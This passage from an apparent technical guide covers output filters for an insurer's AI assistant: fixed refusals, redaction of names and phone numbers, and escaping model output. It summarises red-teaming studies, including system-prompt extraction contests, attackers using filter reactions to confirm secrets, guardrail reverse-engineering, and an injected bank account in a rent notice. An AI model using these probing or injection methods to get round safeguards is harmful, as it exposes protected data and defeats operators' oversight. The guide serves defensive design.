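These results are about databases, so applying them to language models is an inference. An output filter checks a draft that the user hasn't seen, and that draft depends on the claim file and the model's instructions as well as the conversation. Someone with only the conversation usually couldn't predict whether the filter would fire. The filter's refusals are therefore generally not simulatable, and any of them may reveal something about the file.

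If the filter blocks a reply about the other driver's insurer only when both drivers have the same insurer, a customer who knows the rule can infer this from a refusal, just as the user in Nissim's example can work out the three fives.

A rule that treats every output the same way is simulatable, because the user can predict what it will do without knowing what's in the file. For example, the insurer could refuse every question about whether another person is a customer. Running the same filter on every output doesn't make the response predictable in this way, because the result still depends on the draft. A filter that masks all phone numbers will show a mask only if the draft contained a phone number.

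Randomness in the model's drafts doesn't stop refusals from revealing hidden information. The filter may block one draft and allow another when the user repeats the question. This makes a single refusal weaker evidence, but a prober can ask repeatedly and compare refusal rates.

Simulatable refusals don't hide the filter's boundary from a prober, because users who can predict every refusal already know where the boundary is. This is harmless when the rule protects a phone number, since knowing the rule doesn't reveal the digits. But if the rule is meant to block forgery instructions and misses some wordings, anyone who can predict its decisions can find those wordings without sending a request.

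## Refusing outright

A refusal delivers the least text of any response to a flagged draft. In return, it should protect the other driver completely, but a badly written refusal can include the value it is meant to withhold.

### How to write a refusal

The system should discard the whole draft, including the parts that looked harmless, and send a fixed message instead. The operator should write this message in advance, without using the model that wrote the draft, and the message should stay the same whatever the draft contained.

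The insurer's message could say, "I can't send a reply to that. Please ask me something else, or call the claims team on the number printed on your policy." This tells an honest customer what to do next. It doesn't mention other drivers, phone numbers or receipts, so someone probing the system learns only that the filter fired.

The insurer can safely vary the message based on things the customer already knows, such as the language they wrote in. But the message shouldn't vary with the draft, so there shouldn't be a separate error code for each rule, or an apologetic wording for privacy and a stern one for forgery.

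The operator still needs to know the reason for each block to find the filter's mistakes, so the system should record it in a log that customers can't read. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint between AI agents and a company's data that works this way. When the checkpoint denies a request, it returns a failure to the agent with no reason or rule name, and writes the decision to an audit record.

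Discarding the draft doesn't undo anything an agent did before writing it. Millstone and colleagues compared their checkpoint with a second model that reviewed only the agent's text, after the agent had used its tools. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The reviewer's failure rate was 58.6%, while the checkpoint had no failures. This measure favours the checkpoint, because it counts data that reached the agent even if the user never saw it. But if an insurer's assistant has already sent an email or made a payment, a refusal at the end can't recall it.

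### Why the model shouldn't explain

A model that refuses in its own words can reveal what it is withholding. *Subjects, Not Authors* tested nine model configurations that were instructed to protect certain fields of a trade document, including the names of the companies involved. The 895 attempts to extract these fields produced the 52 leaks mentioned earlier, and in 27 of those leaks the refusal itself quoted the protected value. Anyone who measured safety by counting refusals would have recorded these 27 leaks as successes.

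Most of the leaks came from a few configurations, and three of the nine never leaked. The experiment had no output filter, so these were the models' own refusals. A filter that searched for the exact names would presumably have caught a refusal that quoted them. But if the system then asked the model for a better refusal, the model could leak the names again, perhaps in a form that the filter would miss.

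A refusal can also confirm a guess without quoting anything. In the experiment described earlier, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave three models a secret code, told them not to confirm or deny guesses about it, and asked them to repeat lists of short random strings. All three models always complied when the lists were unrelated to the code. When a list included a three-character fragment of the code, one model refused 8 times out of 20, another refused 10 times out of 20, and the third never refused.

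The first of these models sometimes explained that it had left out an item because the item overlapped with confidential information. The second gave no explanation. Someone probing the second model would have to compare several replies to notice the pattern, whereas a single explanation from the first is enough.

Keeping a value away from the model helps, but the model may still reveal it when explaining a refusal. Millstone and colleagues built a checkpoint that removed people's email addresses before the agent could read them. In 4 of 1,065 trials, the agent's answer still contained the exact address, because the agent had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In some of these cases, the agent gave the address while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it.

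A secret can also influence a model's text without appearing in it, as in the earlier stories. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a small model with a hidden PIN wrote lists of numbers. From a single list, the researchers picked the right PIN out of five possibilities in 193 of 250 trials (77%, compared with 20% by chance). Only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN itself, so a filter for exact copies would have passed nearly all of them. Accuracy stayed above 73% even after the researchers excluded near-copies.

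The effect disappeared when the model had little freedom. When it had to list the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and accuracy fell to chance. The experiment didn't test refusals, but it supports using a fixed message for them, because a fixed message gives the model no freedom.

### The strongest evidence for blocking

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report the best result for an output filter. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a model's instructions and compared nine set-ups, one with no defence. An attacking model sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve its next attempts.

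Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed almost completely. Rules such as never revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds. The most durable of these defences placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions, and lasted 277 rounds. Deep and colleagues report that the output filter, a separate piece of code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

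The number of attacks is unclear. Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000 in total. Three of the runs used the filter alone and three combined it with the other defences, so the figure for each set-up may be 15,000.

More seriously, the comparison didn't count what the blocks revealed. A program searched each reply for the secrets, the name of the model's assigned character, and any seven consecutive words from the instructions. A block contains none of these, so it scored zero however much an attacker could infer from it.

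The same paper provides evidence that blocks are informative. In one campaign, the attacking model detected that the system blocked one wording of a request but partly answered a slightly different one. It built on the second wording and soon extracted nearly everything. The campaign must have targeted one of the other defences, since the output filter never leaked by the paper's measure. Deep and colleagues also list changes in a model's refusals among the ways attackers extracted information from the weaker defences. Their scoring could not have detected such a leak through the output filter.

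The filter and the scoring program also ran much the same check, for exact text from the instructions. Both would catch a secret in plain form and miss one that was encoded or paraphrased, a gap that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The zero therefore mainly confirms that the filter worked as programmed.

The filter did make some difference. When Deep and colleagues removed it from the set-up that combined all the defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. But the worst leak scored 0.1, and revealing one complete secret would have scored 0.3, so none of the attacks did that. With the other defences in place, the filter protected only the character's name and fragments of the instructions in this test.

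The scoring also didn't account for honest users, so a filter that blocked every reply would have done equally well. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. Even so, the comparison gives good reason to run the check in separate code, because a text search will still find a match when an attacker has gotten the model to ignore its instructions.

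### A filter that reveals what it blocks

The strongest evidence that blocking text reveals information comes from the 2023 paper *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, which examined filters that stop a model from reciting its training data. Such a filter keeps an index of the training text and prevents the model from completing any sufficiently long passage that appears in it. In the version the researchers built on, the model continues with its next most likely word instead, so the user sees no refusal message.

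Such a filter reveals training data by making certain outputs impossible. Any passage the system produces can't be in the index, so if the system fails to produce a passage that the model would otherwise almost certainly have written, that passage probably is in the index. A prober can therefore test guesses about private text. A long secret is vulnerable because the prober can confirm it a piece at a time, as with the door code in the previous section.

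The attack mentioned earlier, which recovered about 90% of the secret keys, was a simulation of this effect. The researchers added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the index of a filter around GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. The models had never been trained on these keys, so the keys could only have leaked through the filter. The attack took roughly 340,000 requests per key, and its success rate was almost the same for all three model sizes tested.

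The researchers then tested a real product, GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that could block suggestions resembling its training data. They checked whether Copilot would write code added to a popular open-source project on different dates. With the filter on, it could write all the tested code from after October 2021, but it often couldn't write older code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data in about October 2021, which was also the cut-off date for other models from OpenAI, Copilot's supplier.

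This experiment showed that the effect appears in a commercial product whose filter the researchers couldn't inspect, though it exposed nothing private because the code was public. Copilot also let users turn the filter off, which makes the inference easier because someone probing the filter can compare outputs with it on and off. An operator shouldn't offer that choice for a filter that protects secrets.

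Differentially private training doesn't solve the problem. It limits how much any single document can influence the model, but not how much a document can influence the filter. Adding one document to the index is enough to change what the filter blocks.

Even a well-written refusal can leak information, because the prober learns from the fact that the system blocked the text. The filter that Deep and colleagues tested has the same weakness in principle. It blocks any reply containing a true secret, so if a prober persuades the model to repeat a guess, a block can confirm that the guess is correct.

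The insurer can avoid part of this problem by choosing a different rule. If its filter blocks only phone numbers on a list of customers, a prober can find out whether a number belongs to a customer by asking the assistant to repeat it. Blocking everything in the format of a phone number prevents this, but it causes more false positives, such as the number of the garage, which the customer may need.

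### What attackers learned from filters in a contest

Researchers have since seen people use a filter's reactions in this way. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference. Some teams defended a secret of six random characters in a model's instructions, and others tried to extract it. A defence could include extra instructions, a short program that filtered the replies, and a second model that edited them. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024), the rules allowed the filters to protect the secret only by removing it or by refusing to reply.

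The organisers accepted a defence only if the model could still answer ordinary questions, which ruled out a filter that refused everything. Of the 72 defences submitted, 44 passed. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with these 44 and broke every defence at least once, although only about 4% of the conversations ended with a correct guess.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that a filter can leak information as well as fail to stop leaks. The most successful attackers worked out exactly how each defence operated. Some teams also used a defence to check whether they had extracted the real secret, because the system could react differently when a reply contained it. These checks were useful because they didn't count towards each team's limit of ten official guesses per defence.

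The checks mattered even more because all three winning defences had planted false secrets in the model's instructions. A false secret is useful only while the attacker can't distinguish it from the real one, and a filter that reacts only to the real secret shows the attacker which one it is. Two of the winning teams wrote filters that also reacted to the false secrets, and an operator who uses false values should do the same. Attackers still got past some of these defences by collecting the false secrets and ruling them out.

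The organisers found it very difficult to design an effective filter, even though the defenders knew which six characters to protect. Attackers could keep trying until something worked, while the defences stayed fixed. They often succeeded by getting the model to express the secret in a form the filter allowed. Longer conversations also helped. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of successful conversations, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. Deep and colleagues tested only single-message conversations, so their perfect result doesn't cover a method that worked in the contest.

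The contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now very old, so the success rates may be a poor guide to current models. The lesson about filters is less dated, because a program that searches for six characters reacts the same way whichever model wrote the text.

### How much a refusal should explain

When the refusal is a fixed message, a customer whose question triggered the filter by accident can't tell what to change, and may give up or rephrase the question at random. An explanation would help that customer, but it would also help someone probing the filter.

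Withholding explanations doesn't keep a filter's rules secret for ever. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the outputs of three commercial chatbots to imitate their safeguards, achieving a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees. The case for a terse refusal is therefore that it slows down people probing the filter and reveals less about each draft, which may contain private details that aren't part of any rule.

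*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a safeguard's explanations affect both an attacker and an agent acting on a user's behalf. The safeguard checks each of the agent's actions before it happens. When it rejects an action, both the agent and the attacker can read its message.

In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after reading a notice from the landlord. The rent has risen by €100, but an attacker has added a line to the notice with a different bank account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the safeguard rejects the change.

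If the system tells the agent only that the request can't be completed, the agent abandons the rent increase and the attacker learns almost nothing. If the system explains that a new account must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. It is better for the system to tell the agent that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker has no condition to fake.

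Man and colleagues compared a fixed message with two kinds of explanation. For the first, the safeguard followed hand-written rules, which already told it not to reveal how it detected problems or suggest steps that an attacker could satisfy with a false claim. For the second, it also used written lessons from practice against an attacking model that read every message. Each scenario allowed five attempts, and an attack or an honest task counted as successful if any of them worked.

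| Message after a rejection | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation with lessons from practice | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Under the hand-written rules, explanations helped attackers far more than honest users. In a different set of tests, where the attacker's text was fixed in advance, adding explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from attackers reading the explanations and adjusting their text.

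The last row reflects both better decisions and better messages, because the safeguard had learned lessons about both. Man and colleagues separated the two effects in another test, which used a stronger model as the safeguard. When they kept the improved decisions and replaced the fixed message with the learned explanations, the share of honest tasks completed rose from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%.

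The practice worked only if the attacking model could see the messages. When Man and colleagues hid them during practice, the attack success rate in the later test was 39.5%, about the same as with the hand-written rules. An operator who writes explanations should therefore test them against an attacker who reads and exploits them. Man and colleagues ran the practice only once for each version, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

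The gain from explanations also depends on who the attacker is. In these tests, an honest user made the request, a third party interfered, and the safeguard had a copy of the original request that the attacker couldn't alter. The insurer's customer may be the attacker, and then the original request can't be trusted. Man and colleagues also tested that situation, but every request was harmful, so there were no honest users for an explanation to help.

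The rent example still suggests that reasons based on the user's own request are relatively safe to give. The good message relied mainly on that request, while the bad one disclosed a condition of the safeguard. For the same reason, the insurer can remind a customer which claim they asked about, but shouldn't mention what the filter found in the draft.

Matching the reason for a refusal to the blocked draft is risky, even if the reason sounds harmless. "I can only discuss your own details" reveals nothing if every customer sees it on the help page, but if the system sends it only when a draft contains somebody else's details, it confirms that the file holds some. A specific reason can also help someone who wants forgery instructions, because it shows that the filter detected the subject and that different wording might get past the filter.

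The insurer can avoid this risk by listing all the common reasons in every refusal: "I can't share other people's details, help with documents that aren't genuine, or give legal advice." An honest customer can often tell which of these applies. A prober still learns only that the filter fired, because the list never changes. The message is longer. It might also offend a customer who asked an innocent question, so the insurer should add that the filter makes mistakes.

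If a customer still can't tell what went wrong, the claims team is better placed to explain than the assistant. A member of staff can check who is calling, look up the reason in the log and decide how much of it to share.

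## Redacting the offending part

Redaction removes only the other driver's phone number from the insurer's reply, whereas a refusal would also withhold the status of the claim. The system finds the offending span, chooses a replacement, checks whether the remaining text still reveals the value, and delivers the result.

A slightly longer draft shows how each step can fail. Suppose the insurer is British and the accident happened in the car park of a small office. The customer knows the other driver is one of eight colleagues: Ana Ruiz, Ben Cole, Dan Shaw, Eva Lind, Ian Moss, Marta Silva, Peter Novak or Christine Walker. The draft reads: "The other driver, Marta Silva, has accepted the blame. Marta Silva reported the accident at the front desk. Her number is 07700 900417." The insurer wants to hide both the name and the number.

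### Finding the span

A simple pattern can find a phone number because it has a recognisable format, but names have no such format. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four ways of removing personal data from CVs before a language model read them. Patterns alone caught 88.9% of the data but missed every name that the developer hadn't listed in advance. The other three also used a model trained to recognise names, and they caught all the personal data in this one workflow. The fastest of them took about 13 milliseconds, while the language model took about nine seconds to respond.

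An output filter that relies on patterns alone can miss names and addresses. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) describes an assistant that answers from documents, with a filter that searched only for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit numbers. For 35 of 40 documents containing a protected name or address, the filter let it through in response to at least one of three differently worded English questions.

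Detectors also differ in recall, the share of sensitive items they find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four common detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, and Google's detector found 93%. Amazon's found 77% and Microsoft Azure's found 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information the annotators recorded.

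In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared a detector they had built at Cisco with three others. They adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged a given kind of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on artificial sentences in eight languages.

| Kind of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
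|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | not compared |
| Social Security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | not compared | not compared |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | not compared |

These figures favour Cisco's detector, because Hsu and Berlin scored all four against their own definitions, which they had also used to train it. Under the dataset's original labels, its recall for Social Security numbers fell from 92.3% to 23.7%, although its output hadn't changed. The original labels counted many bare strings as identity numbers even when nothing in the sentence suggested they were. A vendor's recall figure therefore means little unless the operator knows how the test data was labelled.

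Detectors also work less well in some languages than in others. For card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels recognised, Cisco's detector found at least 96.9% in each of six European languages but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI's detector on 32 datasets. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are sensitive. The detector averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. For names in one collection of general texts, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. These last scores may understate how well it works, since OpenAI designed it to find private individuals and texts of this kind often mention public figures. In the detector's model card, OpenAI (2026) describes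 it as one component of a larger privacy system.

Large language models are better than Presidio at finding sensitive facts that have no fixed format. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion, health and criminal offences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number, and Claude found 84%. They caution that artificial text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text does.

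But language models also miss some names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as Albanir, which resembles Albania. Twelve models recognised these names 20–40% less often than common American first names, so people with unusual names get less protection. Ordinary requests can make this worse. When a user had asked for a name to stay intact in a rewritten text, a model writing an anonymous summary of the conversation sometimes obeyed that request and kept the name.

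A detector can also find a value and misclassify it. In an example from Hsu and Berlin, one detector labelled a German speaker's credit card number as a phone number. An operator who masks phone numbers but blocks card numbers would then mask the card number instead of blocking it.

Even a detector with good recall can miss names in a long text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives recall of about 95% as the practical benchmark for clinical notes, and lists recent systems with recall from 86% to 99.6%. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each name, and its misses are independent, it finds all the names in a text with 20 different names only 36% of the time. Repeated names are easier, because once the detector has found "Marta Silva" in one sentence, the system can search the rest of the draft for exact copies.

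Improving the detector doesn't settle what the operator considers sensitive. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They agreed with the paper's labels on 89.4% of the items it classed as sensitive in any setting, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on the context. The insurer has to settle such cases in a written policy before it can measure whether a detector follows that policy.

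### Choosing the replacement

For each kind of replacement, the table shows how many of the eight colleagues could still be the other driver and how many phone numbers are possible. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, which gives at most a billion. For now, the counts leave out clues elsewhere in the draft, such as the word "her".

| Replacement | Name and number as delivered | Colleagues left | Phone numbers left | What the replacement reveals |
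|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) | 8 | 1 billion | Nothing, if no gap shows |
| Fixed mark | [REMOVED], [REMOVED] | 8 | 1 billion | That the system hid something, and in how many places |
| Type tag | [NAME], [PHONE] | 8 | 1 billion | Also what kind of value it was |
| Same-length mask | `***** *****`, `***********` | 2 | 1 billion | The length of each word or number |
| Partial mask | `M**** S****`, `*******0417` | 1 | 100,000 | Part of the value |
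| Numbered tag | [PERSON_1], [PHONE_1] | 8, or 2 with local knowledge | 1 billion | Which mentions refer to the same person |
| Realistic substitute | Clara Jensen, 07700 900862 | 8 | 1 billion | Nothing, if the reader believes it |

Deletion reveals the least, but deleting only the marked words would leave "Her number is ." in the reply, so the system has to remove or rewrite the whole sentence. The reader gets fluent text but may not realise that anything is missing.

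A fixed mark shows that something was removed, but the reader has to guess what. A type tag makes the sentence easier to follow, but it can also reveal information. The tag in "Her number is [PHONE]" reveals little, because the wording already shows what is missing. Other tags can reveal a lot. For example, a customer who reads "We have also contacted [HOSPITAL]" can infer that someone needed medical treatment.

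Masks that preserve length are risky for names. Only Marta Silva and Peter Novak have five letters in both their first name and surname, so a mask showing those lengths narrows the name to two people. The phone number's length reveals nothing because all British mobile numbers are equally long.

If a mask shows the last four digits of an employee's phone number, a customer who has the office phone list can almost certainly find her name and the rest of her number, even though the four digits alone leave 100,000 possible numbers. Partial masks work better when readers are checking their own data, such as which of their bank cards a shop has charged.

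Numbered tags give each mention of a person the same label, so the reader can follow who did what. In the insurer's draft, they show that the other driver also reported the accident. A customer who saw only Dan Shaw and Marta Silva at the front desk that morning could use this link to narrow eight candidates to two. With plain [NAME] tags, the driver and the person who reported the accident could be different people. If the system keeps the same number for a person across several replies, a reader can also connect facts from separate conversations.

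Realistic substitutes read naturally, but they make the reply false. The customer may notice that nobody called Clara Jensen works in the office. If the system happened to choose "Peter Novak", it would blame an innocent colleague, and a made-up phone number may belong to a stranger. Substitutes work better when a program can restore the real values before a person reads the text. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes such a system, which replaces a user's personal data before sending a request to an outside model.

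Jathanna also asked a language model to recover the hidden values from 100 requests. The model recovered 1.53% of the values from text with type tags and none from text with substitutes. The difference is small, and the model had only the requests to work from.

### Checking the text that remains

In the insurer's draft, the word "her" rules out the four men. If the system uses numbered tags and the customer saw Dan Shaw and Marta Silva at the front desk, only Marta Silva remains, and the customer can identify her without breaking any of the masks.

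Researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Language models with web search can now make similar inferences from ordinary prose.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews about how people use AI at work. They based each interview on a real person's public web pages, removed any personal names, and asked language models to identify the interviewee. With web search, the best models identified about 48% of the interviewees. Three models also identified 15–28% without searching, using what they had learned in training.

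Wen and Li tested several kinds of redaction on 143 interviews that at least one model had already managed to identify.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success of 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No further masking | none | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks chooses what to remove | 2.64% | 35.1% |

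In 85.3% of the interviews, at least one attacker could still identify the person after Presidio's masking. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. False details protected 44 of the 143 people from every attacker. In other interviews, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

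These rates don't apply to the general public. The interviewees had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so there was plenty to find in a search. The other driver may have no such pages, but the insurer's customer knows who was at the front desk, which no search engine could reveal.

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how much sensitive information a reader could still infer from a redacted text. They broke 514 real emails and essays into 8,053 facts, including implied ones. For example, an email that mentioned attending a meeting at a company might imply that the writer worked there. Masking words removed only 36–52% of the facts that a security policy prohibited. This is much worse than the recall figures for phone numbers, because many of the prohibited facts, such as a company's business strategy, had no single word to mask.

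Before delivering masked text, a system can check for such leaks by asking a model to infer what was hidden. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) did this with texts about companies. After masking each text, the researchers asked a language model to guess the company, its industry and the date of writing. They accepted the text if the model got both the company and the date wrong, and otherwise processed it further.

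The insurer could give a second model the masked reply and the list of colleagues, then ask it who the other driver is. If the model can narrow the list, the system should remove more text or refuse. But a failed guess doesn't prove that the reply is safe. Wen and Li's results suggest that the second model should have web search if the reader does, which would add to the delay and cost. The search queries could themselves send confidential details to another company, so this check may be better suited to testing artificial examples before launch.

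### How much usefulness masking costs

The customer doesn't need the other driver's name in the insurer's reply. The choice of mask matters more when the next reader has to reason about several people.

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from eleven standard tests, with and without masking. Masking with numbered tags lowered the models' average scores by 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points. Most of that loss came from a test in which the models had to answer from supplied documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. An assistant that reads a masked claim file does a similar job, so an insurer should test it on real questions before relying on masked files.

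Some of the damage came from masking words that weren't personal. In a question about solar eclipses, the masking tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered location tags, and the model being tested chose the wrong answer. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was masked made no consistent difference.

Deußer and colleagues also compared different masks. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 with type tags and 0.52 with a fixed "[REDACTED]" mark. Numbered tags presumably helped because the model could still tell people apart. However, the scoring may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers could turn a numbered tag back into the original name before scoring an answer, but couldn't do so with "[REDACTED]".

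These models were weaker than current ones, and all the tests used masked input. The results are relevant to an output filter when another model reads the redacted reply, but they don't show how well people cope with the tags.

Other measures of usefulness are harder to interpret. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) used one small model to answer both original and masked requests, and a judge model to choose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the original request in 75–80% of cases, but each set had only 50 comparisons at most, and a preference doesn't show how much worse the other answer was. Jathanna found that text with substitutes scored 94.85% on a measure of similarity to the original, compared with 81.59% for text with type tags. But a false phone number resembles a real one more than "[PHONE]" does, and a customer still can't use it to reach the right person.

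Rewriting the whole text can hide more than masking, but it also loses more harmless information. When Jeon and colleagues had models rewrite each text twice to remove prohibited information, the models removed 57–81% of the prohibited facts, depending on the model. They kept 38–65% of the harmless facts, compared with 73–85% under masking. The model that removed the most prohibited facts also kept the fewest harmless ones. If a secret runs through most of a reply, a thorough rewrite may therefore give the reader little more than a refusal would.

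### Removing the copies that the reader doesn't see

The model may still have access to the phone number after the filter masks it in the displayed reply. When the customer sends another message, the application usually gives the model the conversation so far, often with the documents it has fetched. If the number is still there, the customer can ask for it in another form, such as spelled out in words, and the filter has to catch it again.

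Jathanna's system deals with this by keeping two histories of the conversation. The user sees one with the real values, and the outside model receives one with only substitutes. The insurer's assistant needs a masked history too, so the application should store the redacted reply and discard the draft. It should also remove the other driver's phone number from the claim file before the model reads it, unless the task requires the number.

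The experiment with the pattern-based filter supports checking requests as well as replies. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* reports that adding a model to check each question left no observed leaks of names or addresses in English, Chinese or German. A few leaks remained in Arabic and more in Swahili, perhaps because the added model's instructions were only in English.

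The original text can also survive in logs. AWS warns that if an operator turns on logging for Amazon Bedrock, the log always stores the original request, even when the filter masked it for the model. The operator has to mask the log separately. Agents may also keep notes between conversations. In Amazon's memory service for agents, the built-in long-term memory leaves out personal data by default, but AWS says the short-term memory keeps the original text.

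A clean final answer can also hide what an agent did with its tools. Wen and Li told their models to protect the interviewees' privacy, and the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. One model put the person's real name into two search queries and then gave no name in its answer. A filter on the answer would have found nothing wrong, although the search company had already received the name.

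### When to redact and when to refuse

Redaction is better than refusal when the sensitive part is a short value that the detector reliably finds in the language of the conversation, and the rest of the reply is useful without it. The reader must also be allowed to know that the value exists, unless the system can delete it without leaving a trace. A claim update that happens to include a phone number often meets these conditions.

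The sentences about Marta Silva need more than masking, because the customer knows so much about the eight candidates. The system should drop the second and third sentences and shorten the first to "The other driver has accepted the blame." The shortened sentence still answers the customer's question about the claim.

Refusal is safer than redaction when a single miss would do serious harm. If someone asks the assistant to list all customers injured in a coach crash, a detector with 95% recall will probably leave some names in the list.

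A visible mark can also reveal what the insurer wants to hide. Suppose the customer asks whether the other driver was drunk, and the filter redacts a failed breath test result but lets "The breath test was clear" through. A customer who knows this and receives "The breath test was [REMOVED]" can infer that the driver failed. The database that refused to give the maximum of three numbers had the same problem.

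Masking both results would hide whether the driver passed but still confirm that the police had tested the driver. To hide that too, the assistant should answer every question about breath tests with "I can't discuss breath tests", even when the file doesn't mention a test.

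## Encoding the output

Encoding changes the form of information in the insurer's reply instead of removing it, as redaction does. The system needs to escape the garage's link and may need to replace the other driver's phone number with a reversible placeholder.

### Why model output is untrusted input

Anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence what it writes. OWASP therefore compares passing model output straight to another program to giving users indirect access to it. In one of its scenarios, a chatbot sends an unchecked reply to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. The insurer's assistant reads messages from garages, so a garage, or someone who has broken into its email account, can affect what reaches the customer's browser and the claims system.

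Ordinary text can cause trouble too. Suppose the garage is called O'Neill & Sons <Leeds>, and the insurer's software has to put this name in four places.

| Where the name goes | What the software should send | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | `O&#x27;Neill &amp; Sons &lt;Leeds&gt;` | The browser treats `<Leeds>` as an unknown tag and doesn't show it. |
| Database query | `WHERE garage = ?`, with the unchanged name sent separately | The apostrophe ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. |
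| Shell command | `'O'"'"'Neill & Sons <Leeds>'` | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, so the command fails. |
| Web address | `O%27Neill%20%26%20Sons%20%3CLeeds%3E` | The ampersand starts a new field, which cuts the name down to "O'Neill". |

In the web page's HTML, each special character becomes a code that the browser displays as the original character. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends this for text between tags. A script that updates the page can assign the name to an element's `textContent` property without escaping it, because that property displays text without interpreting tags.

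The question mark in the database query is a bound parameter. The application defines the command first, with a gap for the name, and supplies the name separately, so nothing in the name can change the command. Escaping the apostrophe would also work here, but OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* strongly discourages relying on it, because the rules differ between databases and OWASP can't guarantee that escaping stops every attack. Deleting the apostrophe would make the database record the wrong name, as MITRE's *CWE-116* points out with the example of O'Reilly.

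Bound parameters can't stand in for a table name or a sort order, so the application should choose those from a fixed list. Bound parameters also don't help if the model writes the whole query. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a model for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. The insurer's developers should write the queries and let the model supply only the values. The insurer should also give the assistant a database account that can't delete tables.

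A shell is a program that runs typed commands. It treats everything between single quotation marks as literal text, but the apostrophe in the name needs its own double quotation marks. Python's *shlex* module can add these marks, though its documentation warns that they may not be safe on Windows. The documentation suggests passing the command and its arguments as a list without using a shell, which keeps the data separate from the command, much as a bound parameter does.

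In a web address, percent-encoding replaces a special character with a percent sign and a two-digit code. The application has to do this before it assembles the address, because afterwards no program can distinguish an ampersand in the garage's name from one that separates two fields.

### Wrong and doubled encoding

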